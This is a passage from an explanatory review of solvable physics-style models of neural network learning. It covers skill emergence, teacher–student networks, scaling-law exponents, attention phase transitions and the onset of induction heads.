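| Compute | a/(a+2) | 0.23 | 59% |

An ordinary network first has to discover the parity functions. Nam and colleagues represented this extra work with a single constant, which slowed learning 22-fold. They fitted it to a two-layer network that learned one skill, and it predicted when each of five skills would emerge in another network, with a = 0.6. The fitted constant for data was 800 examples per skill, which places the first skill at about 1,350 training examples and the fifth at about 17,700. The constant for width was four hidden neurons per skill. The predictions for data and width also held approximately, although the width results varied a lot between runs. The network took longer than the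 model to perfect a skill, because several neurons contributed to it and developed at different speeds. In a transformer trained with a = 0.9, the time at which a skill emerged grew as k^1.9, which matches the model's prediction.

The formula also gives the sharpness of each rise. A skill reaches half its final strength at time ln(1/r₀ − 1)/(2ηS·p_k), and the rise from 5% to 95% lasts 2·ln(19)/(2ηS·p_k). Relative to the time of the midpoint, the width of the rise is therefore

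5.9/ln(1/r₀ − 1).

The relative width is 85% for an initial strength r₀ of 10^−3, 43% for 10^−6 and 21% for 10^−12. Squaring r₀ halves the relative width, so a width of 1% would require an initial strength of about 10^−256.

Such a rise is not strictly a phase transition, because each skill follows its own smooth equation and adding skills does not make the rises sharper. There is also no second state that could take over, as there is in the perceptron. A logarithmic time axis makes the rise look more sudden, as it does with grokking. With r₀ = 0.001, a skill goes from 5% to 95% while training time increases 2.5-fold. Successive rises also overlap more and more. At this r₀ and a = 0.6, the second skill starts after the first is almost complete, but the fifth reaches 5% when the fourth is only at 22%.

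### A student that finds the teacher's neurons one by one

In a teacher–student version of the idea, the rises do become sharp as the system grows. *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (Ren, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) studies a teacher that sums the outputs of many hidden neurons, weighting the p-th neuron in proportion to p^−b. Each teacher neuron represents a skill. The student is also a two-layer network, trained by gradient descent on one new example per step.

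The proof assumes that the inputs are Gaussian, that the teacher neurons' weight vectors are at right angles to one another, and that there are far fewer teacher neurons than input dimensions. It also assumes that the neurons' activation function, such as z⁴ − 6z² + 3, is symmetric around zero and has an information exponent above 2. This means that a teacher neuron's output is uncorrelated with every linear or quadratic function of the inputs, so a student neuron that starts in a random direction gets almost no information about which way to turn.

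With N inputs, the squared overlap R² between a student neuron and a teacher neuron typically starts near 1/N. For the example function, suitably scaled, and a teacher neuron of strength s, it grows at the rate 8s·R⁴ while it is small. Starting from R₀², this gives

R²(t) = R₀²/(1 − t/t*), with t* = 1/(8s·R₀²).

With 10,000 inputs and R₀² = 0.0001, R² is still only 0.001 at 90% of the time t* and 0.01 at 99%, so nearly all of the alignment happens around the end of the plateau. Ren and colleagues prove that, as N grows, the window in which the student recovers a teacher neuron becomes vanishingly short compared with the plateau before it. This sharpening with system size resembles a phase transition, but it occurs along a training run. The plateau is long because the student is moving through a region where the gradient is tiny, not because it has to cross a barrier.

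Nam and colleagues could analyze each skill separately because they designed their model without interactions between skills. In a teacher–student network, several teacher neurons can influence the same student neuron, and student neurons also affect one another. Ren and colleagues show that this interference stays small. Student neurons barely interact while their weights are small, and once one matches a teacher neuron, that teacher neuron no longer contributes to the error. Student neurons therefore specialize one at a time, usually to the strongest teacher neuron first, although a chance initial overlap with a weaker one can change the order.

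When b = 1, the student recovers the p-th teacher neuron at a time proportional to p, ignoring logarithmic factors. This lowers the squared error in proportion to 1/p², the square of the neuron's strength. The weaker neurons still to be recovered together contribute about 1/p to the error, so the loss falls as 1/t. A student with m neurons can recover roughly m teacher neurons, so its loss levels off at a value proportional to 1/m. With compute divided optimally between width and training time, the loss falls as the inverse square root of compute.

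These results hold at a fixed learning rate. Weaker teacher neurons require a lower rate, and if the rate is set to suit the weakest learnable neuron, the loss falls only as the inverse square root of the number of examples. The skills formula gives the same exponent, since contributions of 1/p² correspond to a = 1, which makes a/(a+1) equal to 1/2. In a simulation with 2,048 inputs, 1,024 teacher neurons and b = 0.8, the loss fell with compute slightly faster than the predicted exponent of 1/3 implies. Ren and colleagues attribute the difference to the finite number of teacher neurons.

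### Skills that compete for the optimizer

The exponent a/(a+1) for training time depends on the assumption that a skill that appears a tenth as often takes ten times as long to learn. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Physics of Skill Learning* that this assumption can fail with Adam, a widely used optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight. They trained a network on two parity tasks, one ten times as frequent as the other. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn, and the network began to make rapid progress on it just as it finished learning the common one.

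They explain this with a simplified optimizer that uses only the sign of each gradient component, so every weight moves by the same amount. While the network is learning a common skill, that skill determines nearly all the signs. Once its gradient has faded, the next skill determines them and is learned at full speed, however rare it is. In the extreme case, each skill takes equally long to learn, n is proportional to training time, and the loss exponent is a instead of a/(a+1), which for a = 0.6 is 0.6 instead of 0.375.

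Liu and colleagues report that the skills model usually predicts the exponent for parameters well but underestimates the one for training time. When they repeated the experiment with 500 parity tasks, the best-performing settings of Adam tended to give exponents between a/(a+1) and a. They also compare the theory with DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study of language models, where the exponent for parameters was about 0.34. From that value, the skills model predicts an exponent of 0.25 for data, while the original fit gave 0.28 and a later reanalysis of the same results gave 0.37. So even if skill frequencies follow a power law, the scaling law also depends on the optimizer.

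Parameters and data also interact. Chinchilla's formula has separate terms for the two, which implies that extra data lower the loss equally for small and large models. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters repeatedly on limited amounts of text and found that larger models gained more from extra data. This is expected if the scarcer resource limits the number of skills, because a small model lacks the capacity to learn the skills that more data would teach it. Their formula, which softens that limit, fitted the results better than Chinchilla's and better than one that Michaud proposed in 2026. The fit is evidence that the two resources limit learning jointly, but it is weak evidence about whether skills are discrete, because the formula has five adjustable constants.

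### Jumps that come from the metric

All of this would be irrelevant if the sudden abilities of language models were an effect of how researchers score them. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of them are. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If errors are independent, a model that gets 70% of tokens right gives 3% correct answers. At 90% per token the score is 35%, and at 99% it is 90%. Accuracy per token can thus improve steadily while the score rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the arithmetic of GPT-3 models by the number of tokens one would have to edit, the improvement looked gradual. Levi and colleagues explain grokking in a similar way, as a smoothly falling loss crossing an accuracy threshold.

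This objection does not apply to the solvable models, because their jumps occur in continuous quantities, such as the strength of a skill or the overlap with a teacher neuron. In the parity experiments, the loss on each skill also drops abruptly. Individual skills can therefore be learned abruptly while the total loss falls smoothly. This does not show that any particular ability of a language model arose in this way, and the gradual improvement on most of Pythia's tokens suggests that many did not. A score that rises steeply can still be an accurate measure of ability, since a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. Okawa and colleagues (2023) showed that an ability that combines several smoothly improving skills can appear suddenly, because its success rate is roughly the product of theirs.

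The skills hypothesis offers a way to tell these cases apart. An ability that needs one skill, or several of similar frequency, should appear abruptly even in the loss, while one that draws on skills of very different frequencies should improve gradually. Michaud and colleagues point out that how often a skill helps to predict the training text should also indicate the scale at which models will acquire it. Forecasting that scale would require identifying the skill before any model has it. Their gradient method cannot do that, because they applied it only to tokens that a model already predicts well.

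## How far the results carry over to deep networks and language models

The nonlinear models solved above have at most one hidden layer, and most of their inputs are random. Language models have many layers, combine words through attention, and learn from text. Physicists have since solved models with several layers and models with attention, and one group has derived a scaling law from the statistics of text.

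### Deep teachers and deep students

*Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) studies a teacher and student with the same number of layers. The width of each hidden layer is proportional to the number of inputs N, and the number of examples is proportional to N², so the load stays fixed as the networks grow. The student knows the architecture, the amount of noise in the labels and the distribution from which the teacher's weights were drawn. It averages the predictions of all possible networks with that architecture, weighting each by its probability given the examples. No other way of learning has a lower expected error, so the calculated error is a lower limit for every training algorithm. The calculation relies on the replica method.

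With one hidden layer, the teacher's output splits into a linear part, a quadratic part and parts of higher order in the inputs. The linear part has N coefficients and the quadratic part about N²/2, so a number of examples proportional to N² can determine the linear part and at least some of the quadratic part. The cubic part alone has about N³/6 coefficients, too many to learn separately. The student can learn it only through specialization, in which its neurons align with the teacher's. Until then, the higher-order parts act as noise. If the neurons use the tanh function, there is no quadratic part, and the error stays flat as examples accumulate, then drops suddenly when specialization begins.

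Teacher neurons with large output weights affect the labels most, and the student finds them first. When all output weights are equal, nearly all neurons specialize together. When the output weights came in two sizes, one three times the other, there were two transitions, and the second barely reduced the error. Continuously distributed output weights produce an endless series of small transitions, much as networks learn skills in order of frequency.

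In a network with two hidden layers, the first layer specializes first, and the second cannot align with the teacher's second layer until the first has begun to align. When both layers are half as wide as the N-dimensional input, the network has about 0.75N² weights. The second layer began to align at about 2.8N² examples, a load of 3.7 examples per weight. For three or more hidden layers, Barbier and colleagues had to choose an activation function with no linear or quadratic part. All layers then specialize at the same load, but the overlap with the teacher is highest in the first layer and falls with depth. Deeper teachers also require more examples per weight.

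Training can miss the specialized state even when the data determine it. To check the predicted error of that state, Barbier and colleagues started a sampling algorithm at the teacher's weights. When the output weights took only a few values, the same algorithm started from random weights quickly reached the error of the unspecialized state and stayed there for a time that grew exponentially with N. Adam got stuck at about the same error or, with a different activation function, at twice that error. With that function, a student with five times as many hidden neurons as the teacher reached about 1.2 times the unspecialized error but did not specialize. In *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (2025), Barbier, Camilli and colleagues reported that with weights of ±1, sampling from a random start never found the specialized state. As in the perceptron's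 hard phase, a metastable state keeps the algorithms from reaching the specialized state, and no one has proved that every fast algorithm must get stuck there. For continuously distributed output weights, the tests were inconclusive.

Barbier and colleagues suggest that large language models work in a similar regime, because the most efficient use of compute increases parameters and training tokens in equal proportion. That does keep the load roughly constant, but the theory assumes much more than a constant load:

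- **Random inputs.** Barbier and colleagues relaxed this assumption by using images of handwritten digits as inputs. The predicted error matched the measured one except when examples were scarce. A random teacher still produced the labels, so the inputs were realistic but the task was not.
- **A matched student.** Nobody knows of a network with a language model's architecture that generates human text, so there is no teacher whose weights the model could recover.
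- **Ideal training.** Language models learn with optimizers such as Adam, which in these experiments often failed to reach the state that the theory describes.
- **No time course.** The theory covers the outcome of training, so it cannot tell when during training an ability will appear.

Barbier and colleagues themselves hope only that some of their insights remain qualitatively relevant for such models.

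### Attention that switches strategy

For each position in a text, an attention head computes a weighted average of the information at all positions available to it. It gives each of these positions a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The scores can depend on a word's position or meaning.

Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024), in *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, built a teacher that uses both kinds of information. Its attention weights are

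(1 − ω)·(weights based on meaning) + ω·(fixed weights based on position),

with ω between 0 and 1. Sentences consist of two random vectors, which stand for words, and the student is a single attention layer with one trainable weight vector. Its training loss has two important minima. In one, the student's weights overlap with the signal that marks position and not with the teacher's weights, and in the other it is the reverse. At low load the positional minimum is the deeper one. Above a critical load the semantic minimum is deeper, and the generalization error drops noticeably. The critical load rises with ω, since a more positional teacher gives fewer clues about meaning.

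Below the critical load, attention did worse than a linear layer that can use only position, so its advantage depends on having enough data to learn from meaning. But this result concerns the depth of the minima, and gradient descent reliably reached the intended minimum only when it started nearby. From random starts, it could end in either of the two minima or get stuck in a different one.

Researchers have found induction heads in real language models. An induction head continues repeated patterns. If a text contained the token A followed by B, and A appears again, the head promotes B as the next token. This requires an earlier head that copies information from each token to the one after it. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, June 2026) gives a theory of this copying head alone. The inputs are sequences of L random tokens, and the correct output at each position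 is the previous token. In teacher–student terms, the teacher is an attention pattern that always attends to the previous token.

Let u be the lead, the amount by which the previous token's score exceeds the score of every other token. With softmax attention, the previous token gets weight e^u/(e^u + L − 1). The other tokens are random and partly cancel out, so the head can predict a share

q(u) = e^(2u)/(e^(2u) + L − 1)

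of the variation in the correct outputs. If the penalty on the output weights is negligible, the formula of Lavie and colleagues simplifies, up to a constant factor, to

S(u) = u² − κ·q(u),

where κ is proportional to the number of training sequences divided by L. The most probable lead is the one that minimizes S. The table gives the two competing terms for sequences of 100 tokens.

| Lead u | Weight on previous token | Share predicted q(u) | Penalty u² |
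|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0 |
| 1 | 2.7% | 6.9% | 1 |
| 2 | 6.9% | 36% | 4 |
| 3 | 17% | 80% | 9 |
| 4 | 36% | 97% | 16 |

The share rises slowly while the lead is small, then steeply, and levels off beyond a lead of about 3. S therefore has two minima over a range of κ. They are equally deep at κ ≈ 10.6, where the most probable lead jumps from 0.14 to 2.5 and the predicted share jumps from 1% to 61%. This is a first-order transition, like the one in the perceptron.

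Linear attention, a simplified version common in theoretical work, uses the scores directly as weights, so the weights need not add up to 1. In Lavie and colleagues' experiments, it ignored the sequence when trained on 20 examples. By 100 examples, it weighted all positions equally, which shows how often each token appears but not the order. This stage begins with a second-order transition. Copying then gradually replaced equal weighting from about 300 examples. Softmax attention, which starts with equal weights, jumped to copying near 300 examples.

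Single attention layers trained on the copying task closely matched the predictions, both with Adam and with a noisy form of gradient descent. For linear attention, the Adam results include only the runs that reached the deepest minimum, whereas all softmax runs reached it. Lavie and colleagues did not test the theory on a language model or on the two layers that a complete induction head needs.

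The paper's formula gives the threshold for the softmax jump in advance from the sequence length, the vocabulary and the training settings, even if the network's behavior gives no sign of it. The paper concludes that the jump comes without warning and is therefore intrinsically unpredictable from observations of the network, but this is too strong as a statement about forecasting.

In *Attention Head Specialization*, Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) looked for a data threshold in a transformer trained on real text. They trained a small version of BERT, a language model that fills in hidden words, from scratch on fixed data sets of different sizes drawn from books and Wikipedia. They measured how well the best attention head linked each word to the word it depends on grammatically. This ability appeared over a narrow range of data-set sizes, together with abrupt changes in the loss.

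The solvable model has several attention heads that must find the one informative token in a sequence. The signal in that token combines several hidden features of different strengths, and as the load grows, the heads learn the strongest feature first and then weaker ones. Each step is a second-order transition, so the overlap with a feature rises continuously from zero. With weak regularization (a small penalty on large weights), the heads can also start to differ earlier by fitting chance patterns in the training sample, so distinct attention patterns don't prove that the heads have learned distinct features.

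The model also connects thresholds in the amount of data with sudden changes during training. When training starts from very small weights and uses each example once, the time until the first feature emerges is inversely proportional to the curvature of the loss at the starting point. Under strong regularization, the critical load is also inversely proportional to this curvature. A drop in the loss during training can therefore reflect a threshold in the amount of data, but the calculation proves this link only in these limits.

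Catteau and colleagues acknowledge that experiments on finite networks cannot by themselves establish a phase transition. Their BERT experiment also used only one model size, so it lacks the comparison across sizes that provides evidence for a transition in grokking. It shows a steep rise with data in a trained transformer, and the solvable model is one possible explanation.

### Predicting induction heads

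The onset of induction heads during pretraining turns out to be predictable. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with 50 to 350 million parameters and added published models with up to 7 billion. They varied the batch size B, which is the number of sequences per update of the weights, and the context size C, the number of tokens per sequence. The heads appeared after about

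574,000/(B^0.37·C^0.62)

updates. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, this gives 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. With 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, it gives 390 updates, or 820 million tokens. Predicted and observed numbers of tokens had a correlation of 0.986. Model size was the only variable tested that had no significant effect.

Aoyama and colleagues fitted this formula by regression rather than deriving it from a solvable model, and the theory of copying heads predicts the opposite effect of context size. In that theory, the critical number of training sequences grows as L·(ln L)², so longer sequences delay copying. In pretraining, the number of sequences seen before onset is proportional to B^0.63·C^−0.62, so when sequences are longer, copying starts after fewer of them. This is probably because longer passages of real text contain more repeated word pairs to learn from, whereas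 in the copying task a longer sequence mainly adds tokens that the head has to ignore. Aoyama and colleagues use a similar argument to explain why longer contexts delayed learning in another artificial task.

Repetition also determines whether induction heads form at all. Aoyama and colleagues generated artificial text and controlled how often a token recurs within a sequence and how reliably the same token follows it each time. When half of all tokens were recurrences, the fitted threshold for forming induction heads was about 20% reliability, and when only 1% were, it was about 89%. A solvable model of induction heads in language would need to include both statistics, but drawing tokens independently at random fixes them in advance.

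Model size has no effect on when induction heads start to form, whereas the time to specialize in the deep teacher–student networks could grow exponentially with N. The comparison is loose because an attention head is not a hidden neuron. If anything in those networks resembles the formation of induction heads, it is more likely the case of continuously distributed output weights, for which Barbier and colleagues found no clear evidence of such a delay.

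### An exponent from the statistics of text

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) starts from two properties of a text instead of a teacher network. First, the uncertainty about the next token, given the n tokens before it, approaches its lowest value as n^−γ. Second, the strongest correlation between tokens n positions apart falls as n^−δ.

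A training set of D tokens gives only a noisy estimate of these correlations, with an error proportional to D^−1/2. The model can use a correlation only if it exceeds this error, so the longest useful distance n* satisfies

(n*)^−δ ∝ D^−1/2, and therefore n* ∝ D^(1/(2δ)).

If the model makes good use of everything within this distance, its excess loss is the uncertainty that longer contexts would remove, which is proportional to (n*)^−γ. The loss therefore falls as

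D^(−γ/(2δ)).

More data helps by letting the model use text from further back. If correlations in the text fade quickly, δ is large and the exponent is small, because each extension further back requires much more data.

Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ = 0.325 for TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by language models, and γ = 0.265 for WikiText, which consists of Wikipedia articles. If δ were 1, the exponent for TinyStories would be 0.16, and halving the excess loss would take about 70 times as much text. Cagnetta and colleagues instead used the δ measured for each data set and compared their predictions with GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style transformers they trained from scratch. The predicted and measured exponents agreed well on both data sets, and on TinyStories the match was best for models with long contexts.

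A more demanding test looked at how the loss falls with the amount of data at each context length n separately. These curves look very different from one another, but the theory predicts that dividing the loss by n^−γ and the amount of data by n^(2δ) makes them coincide, and it mostly did. A wrong account of how context matters could produce the right slope for the total loss by luck, but it would be unlikely to align all these curves.

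The formula has no adjustable constants, but applying it still required neural networks. Counting how often each long context occurs is infeasible, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of trained transformers. Three types of transformer gave consistent values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. The theory also assumes that a model learns short-range structure so quickly that its loss comes mainly from the limited range of context it can use. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this assumption to fail for shallow networks, so their result depends on the student being deep, even though there is no teacher.

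This derivation does not assume a list of separately learned skills. Other work suggests that power-law scaling does not require a power law in the data either. Cagnetta and colleagues note that Barkeshli and colleagues (2026) found such scaling in networks trained on random walks on graphs, whose statistics have no explicit power law. A 2025 study found power-law scaling that resulted from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. A power law in the total loss is therefore weak evidence for any particular mechanism, including the one proposed by the skills hypothesis.
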